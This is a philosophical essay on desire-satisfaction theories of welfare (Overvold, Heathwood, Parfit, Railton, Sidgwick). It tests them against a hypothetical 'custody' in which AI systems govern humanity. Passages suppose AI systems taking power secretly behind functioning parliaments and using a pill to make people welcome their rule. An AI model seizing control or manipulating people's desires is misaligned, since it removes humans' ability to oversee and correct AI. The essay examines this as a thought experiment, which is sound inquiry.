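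An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, and the person has to expect to end up worse off than under some alternative. But if people voluntarily do what they most want, and what they most want is best for them, no informed person can ever make a sacrifice. Overvold describes a father of modest means who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy. He takes his own life and makes it look like an accident, and his sons finish their education and live happy lives. The father has obviously sacrificed himself, yet the view implies that he did what was best for him.

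Overvold's remedy was to exclude some desires with a scope rule. Heathwood (2011) argues in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* that this is unnecessary, because there are two ways to rank possible lives by a person's desires, and the objection applies to only one.

Under *life preferentism*, the better of two lives is the one the person prefers when comparing them as wholes. Overvold is right about this theory. The father prefers the short life in which his sons go to college, so it must be the better life for him.

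Under *desire satisfactionism*, a theorist ignores that overall preference and adds up the desires the person would have while living each life. Suppose the desire about college has a strength of 100. The short life then scores about 100. In the long life the sons miss college, which subtracts 100 from the father's total, but the remaining decades might bring him satisfactions worth 1,000 more than his frustrations, for a total of 900. By choosing the short life he gives up about 800. So he can knowingly prefer the life that is worse for him, even though his desire about his sons counts toward his welfare.

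Heathwood argues that someone who fully understood these totals could still choose the lower one. In his example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In one, she lives in luxury and enjoys it while everyone else is miserable, and she no longer minds their misery. In the other, she toils and hates it while everyone else flourishes, and she no longer cares that they do. She sees that the life of luxury contains far more satisfied desires, but she chooses the life of toil out of benevolence.

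Another, independent reason to prefer adding up is that people's preferences among whole lives change as they get older. If those preferences determined how good a life was, the same life could be good overall by the person's preferences in youth and bad overall by their preferences in old age. Adding up everything within the life gives a single answer.

Lukas's theses already take this form, since they treat a life's value as the sum of its satisfactions and frustrations. Overvold's objection therefore doesn't show that the unrestricted theory makes self-sacrifice impossible, though too few acts might still count as self-sacrifice under the theory.

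In Heathwood's example, Alice spends Friday evening at a soup kitchen although she would love to go dancing with friends. He argues that this may still be a sacrifice, even though she goes willingly and so apparently wants to be there more than at the disco. The value of an evening at the disco depends on what she would want *while she was there*, such as to hear the next song, not on her preference for the soup kitchen, and dancing might strengthen such desires. If she would instead have spent the whole evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he no longer finds it clear that helping out was a sacrifice, though she would deserve praise either way.

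Parfit defends the same rule with a choice between reading *King Lear* at home and going to a party, as Heathwood explains in his guide to Parfit. Suppose you would be glad of whichever choice you made. If your actual desires determined the value of both evenings, each would be better than the other, which is impossible.

Mariqueo-Russell thinks this reply is incomplete, because some sacrifices hurt while people are making them. A volunteer who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution may feel that he is frustrating stronger desires than he is satisfying. Heathwood's account doesn't explain this feeling, because it appeals to desires the person would have later or if he had chosen differently. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that weak desires sometimes motivate people more than their strength warrants. On this view, the volunteer acts on his desire to help although his desire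 to be in the park is stronger, so he is worse off overall.

Severe depression gives some independent support to the idea that a person can want something without being motivated to pursue it. Mariqueo-Russell cites a man who badly wanted to attend his son's wedding but could not get out of bed. This helps to explain how Ben can want human control as much as Ana does and never do anything about it.

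### Giving up comfort for humanity's future

Heathwood's reply clearly covers people who give up their lives for humanity. He quotes an example from D. W. Haslett of a man who chooses to die in a protest against nuclear weapons because he thinks it might greatly benefit humanity. Like Overvold's father, the man loses decades in which he would have satisfied many other desires, so his choice can easily be a large net loss for him.

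It is less clear what to say about someone who gives up only comfort. Suppose that Ben can finally act on his desire. He can spend his savings and his health on a campaign that will keep humans in control, or he can live comfortably while custody arrives. The comforts would add 300 to his welfare. The result then depends on how strongly he wants human control:

| Strength of Ben's desire | Welfare if he campaigns | Welfare if he stays comfortable | Effect of campaigning |
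|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 300 − 100 = 200 | He loses 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 300 − 200 = 100 | He gains 100 |

The theory implies that the more Ben cares about future people, the less he can sacrifice for them. With the weaker desire he makes a sacrifice, but if he endures the same hardship for the same cause with the stronger desire, he has done what is best for himself.

Heathwood could reply, as he does about Alice, that a very committed Ben would not have been content at home, and that his campaign is admirable whether or not it left him worse off. This is plausible if regret would have spoiled his comfortable life, but less so if he would have enjoyed that life and rarely thought about politics. The 200 he gains by campaigning would then come from the freedom of people he will never meet, and it is hard to see how that makes up for his lost health and savings. Mariqueo-Russell's suggestion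 does not help either, since it applies when someone acts on a weaker desire, and Ben acts on his stronger one.

The difficulty is the same as with the stranger. People who believe that the stranger's recovery benefits Parfit can also believe that Ben is better off overall. Everyone else will think that Ben has made a sacrifice, even though the theory implies that he hasn't. So self-sacrifice adds little to the case against the unrestricted theory that Parfit's example already made.

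### The verdict on custody

Dina loses nothing by custody, because she has no desire that it frustrates. Someone who wanted AI systems to govern would gain by it. These results follow from judging each life by the desires the person has while living it, an approach whose surprising consequences Heathwood accepts. In his guide to Parfit, he imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will make you want them. Heathwood would refuse, but he thinks he would be better off accepting if the new life satisfied more of the desires he would have in it.

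Yu discusses a pilot called Faith, who has long wanted to be an astronaut and could take a pill that makes her equally keen to remain a pilot. If only those desires count, the two options seem equally good for her. But Yu thinks Faith probably also wants to keep the desires that make her who she is, and not to have her mind changed artificially. The pill would frustrate these hidden desires. AI systems might use a similar pill to reconcile people to custody. Ana probably has the same hidden desires, so a pill that made her welcome custody would still frustrate them. Dina has had no such treatment, since she simply grew up without the desire.

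On this view, custody is bad in itself for Ana, Ben and Chen. Ben wants human control for the sake of others, Chen's desire is about herself, and only Ana has worked for what she wants, but these differences affect how much each person loses only if they make a desire stronger or bring further desires with them. If the AI systems took power in secret and left every parliament sitting as usual, all three would be worse off from that day on, even if they never noticed any change.

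## If only informed desires count

Under the unrestricted theory, a desire counts toward a person's welfare even if the person has it only because of a mistake. Under an *informed-desire theory*, a desire counts only if the person would have it with full and vivid information. This difference could matter a lot for custody, since many people want human control because of what they believe about AI systems, and some of those beliefs may be false.

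### From actual to informed desires

In "Moral Realism" (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him feel worse. Clear fluids would soon help him, but he doesn't want them. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things they would enjoy. In "Subjectivism and Idealization" (2009), Sobel imagines never having tasted pineapple and having no desire for it, although he would love it if he tried it. According to Heathwood, James Griffin considered the objection to relying on actual desires "overwhelming".

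Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, had already argued that what a person desires is only "apparent good", because it may disappoint when it arrives, or even be a "Dead Sea apple", which turns to dust in the mouth. He proposed that a person's good is what they would desire with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what getting it would be like. The forecast has to be emotional because people can know about a consequence without being moved by it, as when someone drinks champagne knowing that it will disagree with them.

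Sidgwick did not adopt this definition in the end, but it influenced later philosophers. John Rawls, whom Heathwood quotes, applied the idea to whole lives. He held that a person's good depends on the long-term plan they would choose after reviewing all the relevant facts and what it would be like to carry out each plan. Richard Brandt proposed a test for particular desires. *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (Bruckner 2016) explains that Brandt would count the desires that survive critical reflection on the relevant information, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy".

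However, what a person would want if informed may not suit them as they actually are. In an example of Griffin's that Heathwood quotes, Griffin would like caviar if he had trained his palate, but he hasn't, so giving him caviar now wouldn't benefit him. Railton avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. Call the actual person A and the fully informed version A+. A+ knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no errors in choosing means to ends. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were about to take A's place.

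What A+ wants for A can differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, A may badly need more information, while A+ already has all of it. Lonnie's informed self would know that Lonnie is dehydrated and how unpleasant he would find clear fluids, and would probably still want him to drink them. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and tastes, not because his informed self wants him to drink them. Those facts also explain why his informed self wants this.

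### Why information does not solve the scope problem

If Parfit had known everything about the stranger and the disease, he would still have wanted the stranger to recover, perhaps more strongly, since his sympathy rested on no mistake. Griffin saw that many desires can survive full information in this way, such as the desire that a stranger succeed in life or that people in the next century be happy. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (1998), he says that he wants people in the twenty-fifth century to flourish, as "any moderately decent person would", but that their flourishing will not make his own life better. To exclude this desire, he suggests a list of the things that improve a life, such as accomplishment, knowledge and close relationships. The flourishing of distant generations falls under none of these headings.

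Sidgwick's definition would not count Parfit's desire about the stranger, but the perfect forecast plays no part in excluding it. Sidgwick considers, from the outset, only what people want for themselves and "not benevolently for others".

Railton's adviser does not solve the problem either. An informed Parfit might well want the actual Parfit to hope for the stranger's recovery, because a kind person would. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent and consider only what is good for Parfit would make the definition circular. As Shemmer (2011) points out in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, being benevolent toward people means trying to promote their well-being, which is the idea the definition is supposed to explain.

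The informed-desire theory works best on mistaken desires. Lukas gives the example of wanting to drink from a stream without knowing that it is poisonous, a desire that a warning would normally remove. Worthless desires are harder. Rawls's grass counter might give up if he learned that nobody would use his results, or if he discovered a more absorbing hobby. But Griffin supposes that the man already accepts that the count is useless and interests nobody, and that he makes no logical error, so more facts might not change his desire.

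Heathwood reports a suspicion that theorists who expect information to remove such desires are assuming that an ideal person would not want worthless things. Desire theorists cannot assume this, because it requires some things to be good or bad for people regardless of what they want. Railton accepts the consequence that some people may need "not-very-appetizing things" in order to flourish. So information can remove a worthless desire only when ignorance sustains it. Information also cannot be relied on to remove sensible desires that seem out of scope, because people usually don't have them out of ignorance.

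Griffin tried a stricter standard, on which an informed desire must come from a proper appreciation of the thing desired. The grass counter would probably fail, since there is little in his hobby to appreciate. Griffin admits that this standard makes the desire itself much less important and the nature of its object much more so. Skelton (2011), in *GRIFFIN, James Patrick (1933- )*, describes the difficulty that arises when someone is simply unmoved by accomplishment. Griffin would say that the person lacks understanding, but Skelton thinks that this ignores differences between people, just as an objective list does. The stricter standard would not exclude desires about distant generations, since people who want them to flourish may fully appreciate what flourishing involves.

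Bruckner proposes a more lenient test. A desire counts if the person could, when asked, describe its object in a way that lets others understand what attracts them to it. Someone who wants to watch the sunset would pass if they could mention the gorgeous colours, but fail if they could say only that it was a habit from childhood. By this test, even counting grass can be good for a person who can explain its appeal.

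Ben easily passes Bruckner's test because he can explain what he thinks later generations would gain by governing themselves. A supporter who repeats that humanity must stay in control, but cannot say what would be good about that, would fail. The test therefore excludes desires that rest on empty slogans, but not concern for other people. Bruckner does not present it as a solution to the scope problem, and he expects cases like Parfit's to need a different treatment.

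### How information might change the desire for control

A fully informed person would know how comfortable and free people's private lives are under custody, and how the AI systems make their decisions. They would also know how human governments behave, including the wars they start and the risks they ignore, and would vividly understand what it is like to live in each future. On standard versions of the theory, this information is non-evaluative, so it does not include whether self-government is worth having.

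Full information goes further than the means-or-end test, because it could also change what people think of self-government itself.

Information would most obviously weaken desires that rest on fear. A man might want humans in charge because he expects AI rulers to neglect or imprison people. Under custody they do neither, and he would know that if he were informed. Many people who tell pollsters that AI must stay under human control may have the same fear.

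Being better informed could also disillusion people who want self-government for its own sake. A person who imagines citizens reasoning together about their future might, on seeing the reality vividly, find mostly long meetings and ignored votes. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Some people's attachment to human government may rest on similar ignorance.

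Ben's desire looks much more durable, because it may not rest on any false belief that information could correct. He already knows that future people would be comfortable under custody. He could also learn that AI systems would make better decisions and still want people to decide, just as a parent may want a grown child to choose their own career even if the parent would choose better.

Railton suggests estimating what an informed person would want by starting with small changes in belief, whose effects on desire are fairly easy to predict, and extrapolating from a long series of them. Each step seems to leave Ben's desire in place. But Railton also observes that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. If Ben and an enthusiast for AI rule both knew everything, they might come to agree, and it is hard to say which of them would change his mind.

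Information might also give Dina a desire for human control that she now lacks. She has never lived among people who govern themselves, so her indifference may be like a person's indifference to pineapple before tasting it. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, notes that some musicians describe their first experience of music as amazing, although they had known nothing about it before. Sidgwick thought it especially bad for people when their way of living changes what they want, so that they prefer a lesser good to a greater one. Someone might live "the life of a contented pig" until death and never regret it. He therefore asked what a person would want if they foresaw and vividly imagined every available course of life.

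Dina might see all this and remain indifferent. People can understand a religion very well, including what it means to believers, without wanting to join it. Similarly, she might understand why her great-grandparents cared so much about self-government and still not care about it herself. Much would depend on her temperament, which can't be inferred from the description of custody.

Railton's version of the theory has an awkward consequence for Ana. She cannot restore human control under custody, so an adviser about to take her place might want her to stop wanting it, since the desire could only frustrate her. It would seem to follow that human control is not in Ana's interest, and that custody does her no harm because she can't end it. Sidgwick's definition avoids this result. He noticed that prudent people suppress desires for things beyond their power, such as perfect health, without thinking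 those things any less good. He therefore asked what a person would want *if it were attainable*. Ana's adviser should likewise compare the two futures as if Ana could have either.

### Can one person compare such different lives?

Shemmer suggests that full information might require a person to know about every life open to them, be able to understand that information, have experienced each life, and reason correctly about means and ends. To judge custody for Dina, her informed self would have to know both what it is like to be Dina, who hardly thinks about who governs, and what it is like to be a committed citizen.

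The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that anyone could do this. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, illustrates her point with two kinds of choice. Someone can try liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop, and people normally have to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no stable personality from which to prefer one.

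Norlin replies that Rosati shows how hard it is to imagine such an adviser, but not that one is impossible. A theorist could also require less knowledge, such as only what the actual person is capable of knowing. Railton's method of small steps could also avoid the problem, but only if the order in which people learn things doesn't affect what they end up wanting. He calls this "a big 'if'". Someone who studied the history of dictatorship before hearing about the AI systems' good decisions might reach a different view from someone who learned the same facts in the reverse order.

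The objection is less of a problem in Ben's case than in Dina's. Telling Ben some facts about AI systems and governments may be enough to correct his mistakes. But to acquire a desire for self-government, Dina may need a deep acquaintance with a way of life very unlike her own, and Rosati thinks an adviser could not combine that acquaintance with Dina's own point of view.

### Why should the actual person care?

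Even if an ideal adviser is possible, the adviser's wishes may mean nothing to the person being advised. Norlin illustrates Rosati's worry with a person who hates chocolate. The fact that an imaginary, chocolate-loving self would want a chocolate pie gives that person no reason to order one. Zhuang imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign country and unaware of a music festival near his apartment. With full information he might become a music fan, but he may not care for music now, so it is unclear what he would gain by going.

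Zhuang argues that Railton has no good explanation of why the festival would be good for David. If only David's informed self can tell whether it would be, the theory explains what is good for David by what David thinks is good for him. Railton could appeal to what David already wants, but then David's good would depend on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If Railton appeals instead to what David would want if he were informed, that may not matter to David as he is.

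Railton can reply that most people do care what they would want if they knew more. When people doubt whether something they want is good for them, they usually suspect that they are missing some fact or have not thought clearly. They would doubt it less if they learned that their informed selves would still want them to want it, and more if they learned the opposite. According to Shemmer, Rosati herself allows that an informed viewpoint can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person look for one.

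This reply works for someone who fears AI rule and wants to know whether the fear is justified, but it is less convincing for Dina, who has no doubts and isn't looking for advice. Her informed self might also change in ways that the facts don't require. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information allows but doesn't require, and who then wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person could reasonably refuse. Shemmer therefore suggests that the advice must at least be justifiable in principle to the actual person, or to someone that person has good reason to trust. If Dina's informed self became a passionate democrat, she would have to explain why Dina should care about self-government, and she might not be able to.

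### The case for actual desires

David Enoch questions whether desire theorists have any reason to prefer informed desires. In an argument that Sobel discusses, he points out that replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the correct time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it could not be wrong and there would be nothing to fix. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for that person, it is unclear why anyone should correct those desires first.

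Sobel answers that information gives people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. Someone testing which ice cream they like best might cleanse their palate between flavours so that the taste of toothpaste does not affect the result. This improves the test without assuming that one flavour is best whatever the taster likes. Similarly, a person's view of custody should be a response to what custody is really like.

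In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) defends counting actual desires. He argues that the simple theory can already handle desires based on false beliefs, and that a desire should not count for less merely because a false belief caused it. Heathwood offers a similar defence. He imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating the pie would be good for him in itself, but the illness would frustrate many of his other desires, such as going on a hike, and leave him worse off overall. A theorist who counts actual desires can therefore explain why he shouldn't eat it without guessing what he would want if he knew everything. Avoiding that guess is a considerable advantage for questions about custody.

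Both theories have the same implications for people who want human control only for safety, if desires for mere means do not count. The theories differ when a mistake has produced an intrinsic desire. Suppose a woman grew up on stories about cruel machines and now hates the idea of AI rule in itself, even when she believes it would be kind. If vividly understanding custody would end her hatred, she loses nothing on the informed-desire theory. On Murphy's view, custody frustrates a desire she actually has, regardless of its origin.

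Someone might object to counting a desire that she would lose if she understood the situation better. A defender of actual desires can agree that learning the truth would benefit her, because once her hatred faded, custody would no longer frustrate her. The dispute is about how well off she is before she learns it. Murphy's view seems more plausible here, because during that time AI systems are running the world and she hates it.

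### What survives

On the informed-desire theory, the loss from custody depends on how strongly the person would want human control if fully informed. Suppose Ben's actual desire has strength 50. If full information would leave that desire unchanged, he loses 100 from custody. The table gives the loss for several effects of information, including one in which Dina acquires a desire of strength 20.

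| Effect of full information | Actual strength | Informed strength | Loss if every desire counts | Loss if only informed desires count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's desire is unchanged | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Ben's desire is half as strong | 50 | 25 | 100 | 50 |
| Ben no longer wants human control | 50 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Dina comes to want human control | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

Ana, Ben and Chen all pass the means-or-end test, so reassurance alone would not remove their desires. To lose them, they would have to become disillusioned with self-government itself. This might happen to some people, but none of the three needs a false belief to want what they want, so at least part of each desire would probably survive. Custody would then still be bad for all three. Dina's loss is much more doubtful, because it depends on a desire she has never had and might not recognise as her own.

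Any part of a desire that survives counts in full. As under the unrestricted theory, it makes no difference that Ben wants human control for others while Chen wants it for herself.

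## If only desires about one's own life count

Under an *own-life restriction*, a desire counts toward a person's welfare only if it is about that person or their life. This makes the difference between Ben, who wants human control for others, and Chen, who wants it for herself, decisive. Overvold proposed one version of the restriction in 1980 to allow for the possibility of self-sacrifice, and Parfit proposed another in 1984 to address the case of the stranger.

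### Overvold's test

Overvold set out his test in a note to his article. A desire counts only if the thing wanted could not obtain at a time unless the person existed at that time. If a person S wants p, the desire counts only when

"p obtains at time t" logically entails "S exists at time t".

A wish to eat a good meal counts toward a person's self-interest, because nobody can eat without existing. Overvold's self-sacrificing father wants his sons to attend college, but this wish does not count toward his self-interest, because they could attend whether or not he was alive.

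Overvold argued that a desire counts toward a person's welfare only if the person is "an essential constituent" of the desired outcome. Other outcomes can occur even if the person never exists, so they seem logically irrelevant to how well off the person is. They may still make him happy or miserable, but Overvold counted people's desires about such effects. If custody made Ben miserable, his desire not to be miserable would count, although his desire about humanity would not.

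Overvold held that an act is in a person's self-interest if the person would most want to do it when fully aware of the alternatives and moved only by rational desires that pass the test. On this view, the better future for Ben is the one he would choose if he knew everything relevant and ignored every desire that fails the test.

Ben wants humans to decide their future. At any moment, whether next week or two centuries from now, humans could be deciding their future without Ben existing, so his desire fails the test. Ben's being human makes no difference, because what he wants doesn't require him to be one of the humans who decide.

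Chen wants to belong to a people that decides its future. She cannot belong to anything at a time when she does not exist, so her desire passes Overvold's test. The people could decide its future without her, but the test applies to the whole of what she wants, which requires her to exist.

Ana wants her work for human control to succeed, but this desire, as worded, fails the test. Suppose that in 2090 humans are still in charge because of rules she drafted. Her work is then succeeding, which requires that she existed at some earlier time, but not that she exists in 2090. The desire fails even if she is in fact alive when custody begins, because the test concerns what is logically possible, not what actually happens.

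Ana could express nearly the same ambition by saying that she wants to be doing work that will keep humans in charge. Nobody can be doing work without existing, so this desire passes the test. Yet her welfare hardly seems to depend on which of these two things she wants. Heathwood notes in his guide to Parfit that Overvold tied the test to a particular time to rule out benefits and harms after death. As a result, the test treats lasting achievements strangely, because an achievement can outlive the person who achieved it.

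### Parfit's Success Theory

Parfit's version, the Success Theory, has no such condition about time. His wish for the stranger to recover is about the stranger's life, so under this theory it does not count toward his own welfare.

In one of the cases Parfit used to illustrate the Success Theory in *Reasons and Persons*, he strongly wants other people not to deceive him. This is a desire about his own life, so under the theory deception is bad for him even if he never discovers it. Desire theorists who accept the Success Theory can therefore keep their explanation of what is wrong with the deceived businessman's life.

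In another case, Parfit imagines being an exile who cannot communicate with his children. He wants their lives to go well, but an avalanche kills one of them and he never hears of it. On the Success Theory, this is not bad for him, because his desire was about the child's life.

Parfit then changes the case. Before going into exile, the man tried to give his children a good education, good habits and psychological strength. Their lives later go badly, partly because of his mistakes as a parent. For example, the education he chose makes one of them unemployable. Again, the exile never learns of this. But he strongly wanted to be a successful parent and was not, so his own life has failed in a way that mattered greatly to him. On the Success Theory, this makes his life worse.

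Ana resembles the parent who tried, because her career is part of her life and she wanted it to succeed. If AI systems took control through a loophole in rules she wrote, her own work would have failed, as the parent's did in the case of the unemployable child. If they took control in a way her work could never have affected, her case would be a little more like the avalanche. But Ana set out to keep humans in charge, not merely to draft good rules, so custody would defeat her aim however it came about.

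Ben is like the exile who merely hopes that his children are well. He cares deeply about later generations, but how they live is not a fact about his own life.

### Rewording a remote desire

Parfit admitted that when a theorist counts only desires about our own lives, "it may be unclear what this excludes". Lukas exploits this with a small change to the stranger's case. Suppose Parfit wants to live a life in a world where the stranger recovers, instead of simply wanting the stranger to recover. The new desire is about his own life, at least grammatically, so it seems to count. Yet anyone who thought the original desire irrelevant will think the same of this one. Ben could likewise say that he wants to live in a world where humans decide their future.

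Overvold's test does not rule out this move. Whatever a person wants, they could also wish to be alive while it is so. A person must exist at a time to be alive then, so every such wish passes the test, even a wish to be alive while the number of atoms in the universe is prime. The only limit is that the wish must concern the person's own lifetime, so Ben could not reword his hopes for the twenty-third century in this way unless he expected to live that long.

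Lukas says he knows of no plausible account of "about one's life" that solves the problem, and that it is up to the theory's defenders to supply one. Parfit had sketched an answer. He imagined wanting his life to be such that all his desires come true, whatever they are about. If that desire counted, the Success Theory would collapse into the Unrestricted Theory. He replied that the desire is not really about his own life, and compared it to a *Cambridge change*, in which something new becomes true of a person without anything happening to them. If Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, he really changes. It also becomes true of Confucius that he once lived on a planet where, centuries later, one more cheek was cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Similarly, the stranger's recovery makes it true that Parfit lives in a world where the stranger recovers, but nothing has happened to Parfit.

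The comparison illustrates the idea well but cannot define it. In a standard example of a Cambridge change, Xanthippe became a widow the moment Socrates died, whether or not she knew. Nothing in her body or mind had to change, but becoming a widow was surely an event in her life. A Success Theorist who excluded every desire whose satisfaction makes no real change in the person would also face the objection that Kagan faces, because the deceived businessman's desire for real love would not count.

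A better test for rewording is to split the desire into a part about the world and a part about the person, and suppose that only the first comes true. Imagine that the stranger recovers a day after Parfit dies. Parfit never lives in a world where the stranger has recovered, but if his concern is for the stranger, everything he cared about has happened, so the words about his own life added nothing to the desire.

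Ben's case gives the same result. He would be content for humans to govern themselves long after his death, and that is most of what he hopes for. Chen's case does not. Suppose humans everywhere else govern themselves while she alone lives on an island as the comfortable ward of AI systems. Ben's desire is satisfied, or very nearly so, but hers is completely frustrated, because the reference to herself is essential to what she wants.

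This procedure won't settle every case. Someone might sincerely want to be alive when some event happens, as people once hoped to live to see a moon landing. Part of that desire really is about the person, so a Success Theorist may have to count it even if the event is trivial. But such desires are much rarer than the ones Lukas's trick would produce, and if counting one seems odd, the reason may be that it isn't worth having.

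### Duty, children and teams

Even without rewording, an own-life restriction can allow desires that seem irrelevant to welfare. Barrett, following David Velleman, gives the example of the desire to do one's duty. A person must exist to do his duty, so this desire passes Overvold's test even when the duty requires great sacrifice. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, quotes Robert Adams's similar examples of wanting to tell the truth, or refusing to abase oneself, at great personal sacrifice.

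Suppose Ben believes he has a duty to defend the self-government of later generations, and he ruins his health campaigning for it. His desire that they govern themselves fails the test, but his desire that *he* do his duty to them passes. If that is his strongest desire that passes, the test implies that campaigning is best for him, so it is not a sacrifice, even though Overvold designed the test so that acts like this could count as sacrifices.

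We have another reason to resist that result, besides its oddity. In *Why Should I Be Moral?*, Hooker (1986) compares two unlucky people. One has achieved nothing but has had deep and lasting friendships. The other has spent an entire adult life righting some great wrong, but has had no pleasure, comfort, friendship or knowledge. Hooker thinks that the first person's friendships reduce the sympathy we owe, but that the second person's moral record does not, since we would not feel sorrier for him if he had behaved less well. Hooker concludes that being moral is not in itself good for the moral person.

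Hooker directed this argument at objective list theorists who might count moral success as an achievement. It also weighs against counting the desire to do one's duty, but less clearly, because Hooker does not say what the second person wanted. If righting the wrong had been the great ambition of that person's life, many people would feel sorrier for him had he failed. So the comparison gives a desire theorist a reason to exclude duty done for duty's sake, but much less reason to exclude an ambition like Ana's. Heathwood's distinction between wanting something in the thin sense of being disposed to pursue it and being genuinely attracted to it might help to separate the two. A person who grimly does his duty may want to do it only in the thin sense, while someone who loves the idea of being upright wants it in both senses.

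The restriction also excludes desires that seem highly relevant. In his article on self-sacrifice, Heathwood objects that Overvold leaves out desires for the success of one's children and one's team. If someone's "heart's desire" tonight is for the team to win, and it wins, he cannot see how a desire theorist, of all people, could deny that the evening went well for that person in at least one respect. He raises the same objection to the Success Theory in his guide to Parfit. No hedonist would exclude a supporter's pleasure for being pleasure in someone else's victory, so he argues that desire theorists should not exclude the corresponding satisfied desire.

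A defender might answer that the supporter benefits from caring about the team, not from its winning. Hooker's thesis describes a prisoner serving a life sentence who asks the prison psychologists to make him care about his two cellmates, because he thinks that caring would make his own life more pleasant. They succeed. He wanted the concern for the sake of his own welfare, but it is a concern for theirs, and it would still restrain him if he could escape only by harming them. So a desire can improve a person's life without being about that life. A supporter may similarly gain company, excitement and a sense of belonging from years of following a team. But he would gain most of this from a losing team as well, so the answer does not explain why winning seems better for him than losing.

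The death of the exile's child is a harder case. Most people who heard the story would feel sorry for the father as well as the child, even knowing that he will never find out. If sympathy is a guide to welfare, as Hooker supposes, then the death is bad for the father, and Parfit's theory gives the wrong result. Overvold had persuaded Richard Brandt that a person's interests cannot include everything he wants, but in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice* Brandt calls the restriction counterintuitive and rejects desire theories altogether.

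Hooker (2024) offers some support for the restriction in *Fittingness and well-being*. He imagines that Jack cares more about Jill's professional success than about his own happiness. If every desire counted according to its strength, her success would benefit Jack more than his own happiness would, which Hooker finds implausible. He suggests that desire theorists may need to narrow the range of desires that count, though he does not say how. His judgement is also compatible with a milder view than Overvold's or Parfit's, on which Jill's success could be good for Jack to some degree without being better for him than his own happiness.

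The table shows how the two versions treat the desires discussed so far.

| What the person wants | Overvold's test | Parfit's Success Theory |
|---|---|---|
| That humans decide their future (Ben) | Does not count | Does not count |
| To be alive while humans decide their future | Counts | Does not count if it is only a rewording |
| To belong to a people that decides its future (Chen) | Counts | Counts if a people's condition can be part of a member's life |
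| That my work for human control succeeds (Ana) | Does not count as worded | Counts |
| To do my duty, whatever it costs me | Counts | Probably counts |
| That my children do well | Does not count | Counts only as a measure of how well I raised them |
| That my team wins | Does not count | Does not count |

### Can a group's condition be part of a member's life?

Chen belongs to humanity with or without custody, but under custody humanity no longer governs itself. Custody therefore frustrates the part of her desire that is about the group. A Success Theorist can count this as a loss for her only if what happens to a group can also be an event in a member's life.

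Sports supporters talk as though a team's success can be part of their own lives. They say "we won", although they did not play. Ronald Dworkin defended a more careful version of this idea in his essay "Liberal Community" (1989). An orchestra gives a performance that no musician could give alone, and Dworkin held that each musician shares in the performance's success or failure, regardless of how well he or she played. A violinist who takes pride in the performance is proud of something she did with others, which is different from being pleased for them.

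Dworkin limited the idea by holding that a group has a collective life only in acts that its members' practices and attitudes make collective. An orchestra's musicians play symphonies together, for example, but their love lives are not part of the orchestra's collective life. A political community's collective acts are its official ones, such as passing laws, enforcing them and deciding court cases. A citizen who identifies with the community in this way will think his own life less good if its laws are unjust, even if he did everything he could to make them just.

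Dworkin was concerned with what makes a life successful and not only with what people want, so he was not defending a desire theory. But a Success Theorist can use his point. If a citizen takes part in collective acts, then a desire about how those acts go is partly a desire about something the citizen does. On this view, a desire to belong to a self-governing people is about one's own life in the same way as a violinist's desire for a good performance. This may also explain why the ordinary supporter is a doubtful case, since the supporter watches the match but doesn't play in it.

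Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz reach a similar conclusion by a different route in "National Self-Determination" (1990). They ask what sort of group has a claim to govern itself, and their answer is what they call *encompassing groups*, which include many nations. The members share a culture that covers many important parts of life, and people who grow up in the group acquire it. Members recognise one another as members, and belonging matters to how they see themselves. Membership depends on who they are, not on achievement, and the group is too large for everyone to know everyone else. Margalit and Raz argue that the members' well-being depends in part on whether the group prospers and whether outsiders respect it, because people draw so much of their identity and so many of their options from it.

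Unlike Dworkin's, their argument does not depend on members acting together, so a person who has never voted could still be worse off if outsiders despised or dismantled the culture that shaped him.

### Is humanity the right kind of group?

Chen thinks of humanity as her people, and it is not obvious that humanity qualifies by either standard.

Humanity's size is not the main difficulty. Margalit and Raz have large, anonymous groups in mind, and Dworkin does not require each member to have a noticeable influence. Hundreds of millions of people vote in an Indian general election, and none expects to decide it, but they still take part in something that India does.

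The lack of common institutions is a more serious problem. Humanity has no legislature and no court with authority over everyone. The United Nations is an organisation of states, and most people have no part in what it does. By Dworkin's standard, humanity currently performs few acts that a person could share in. When people say that humanity decided to burn coal or went to the moon, they usually mean that some humans did. A person who wants "humanity" to keep control may therefore want something more like the continued independence of many separate groups than the success of one.

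This matters less for comparing custody with retained control than for the present day. Under retained control, ordinary people have a vote. If they vote in common institutions, humanity would have a collective life of the kind Dworkin describes, and if they vote in separate countries, Chen could share in the collective life of her own country. She could do neither under custody.

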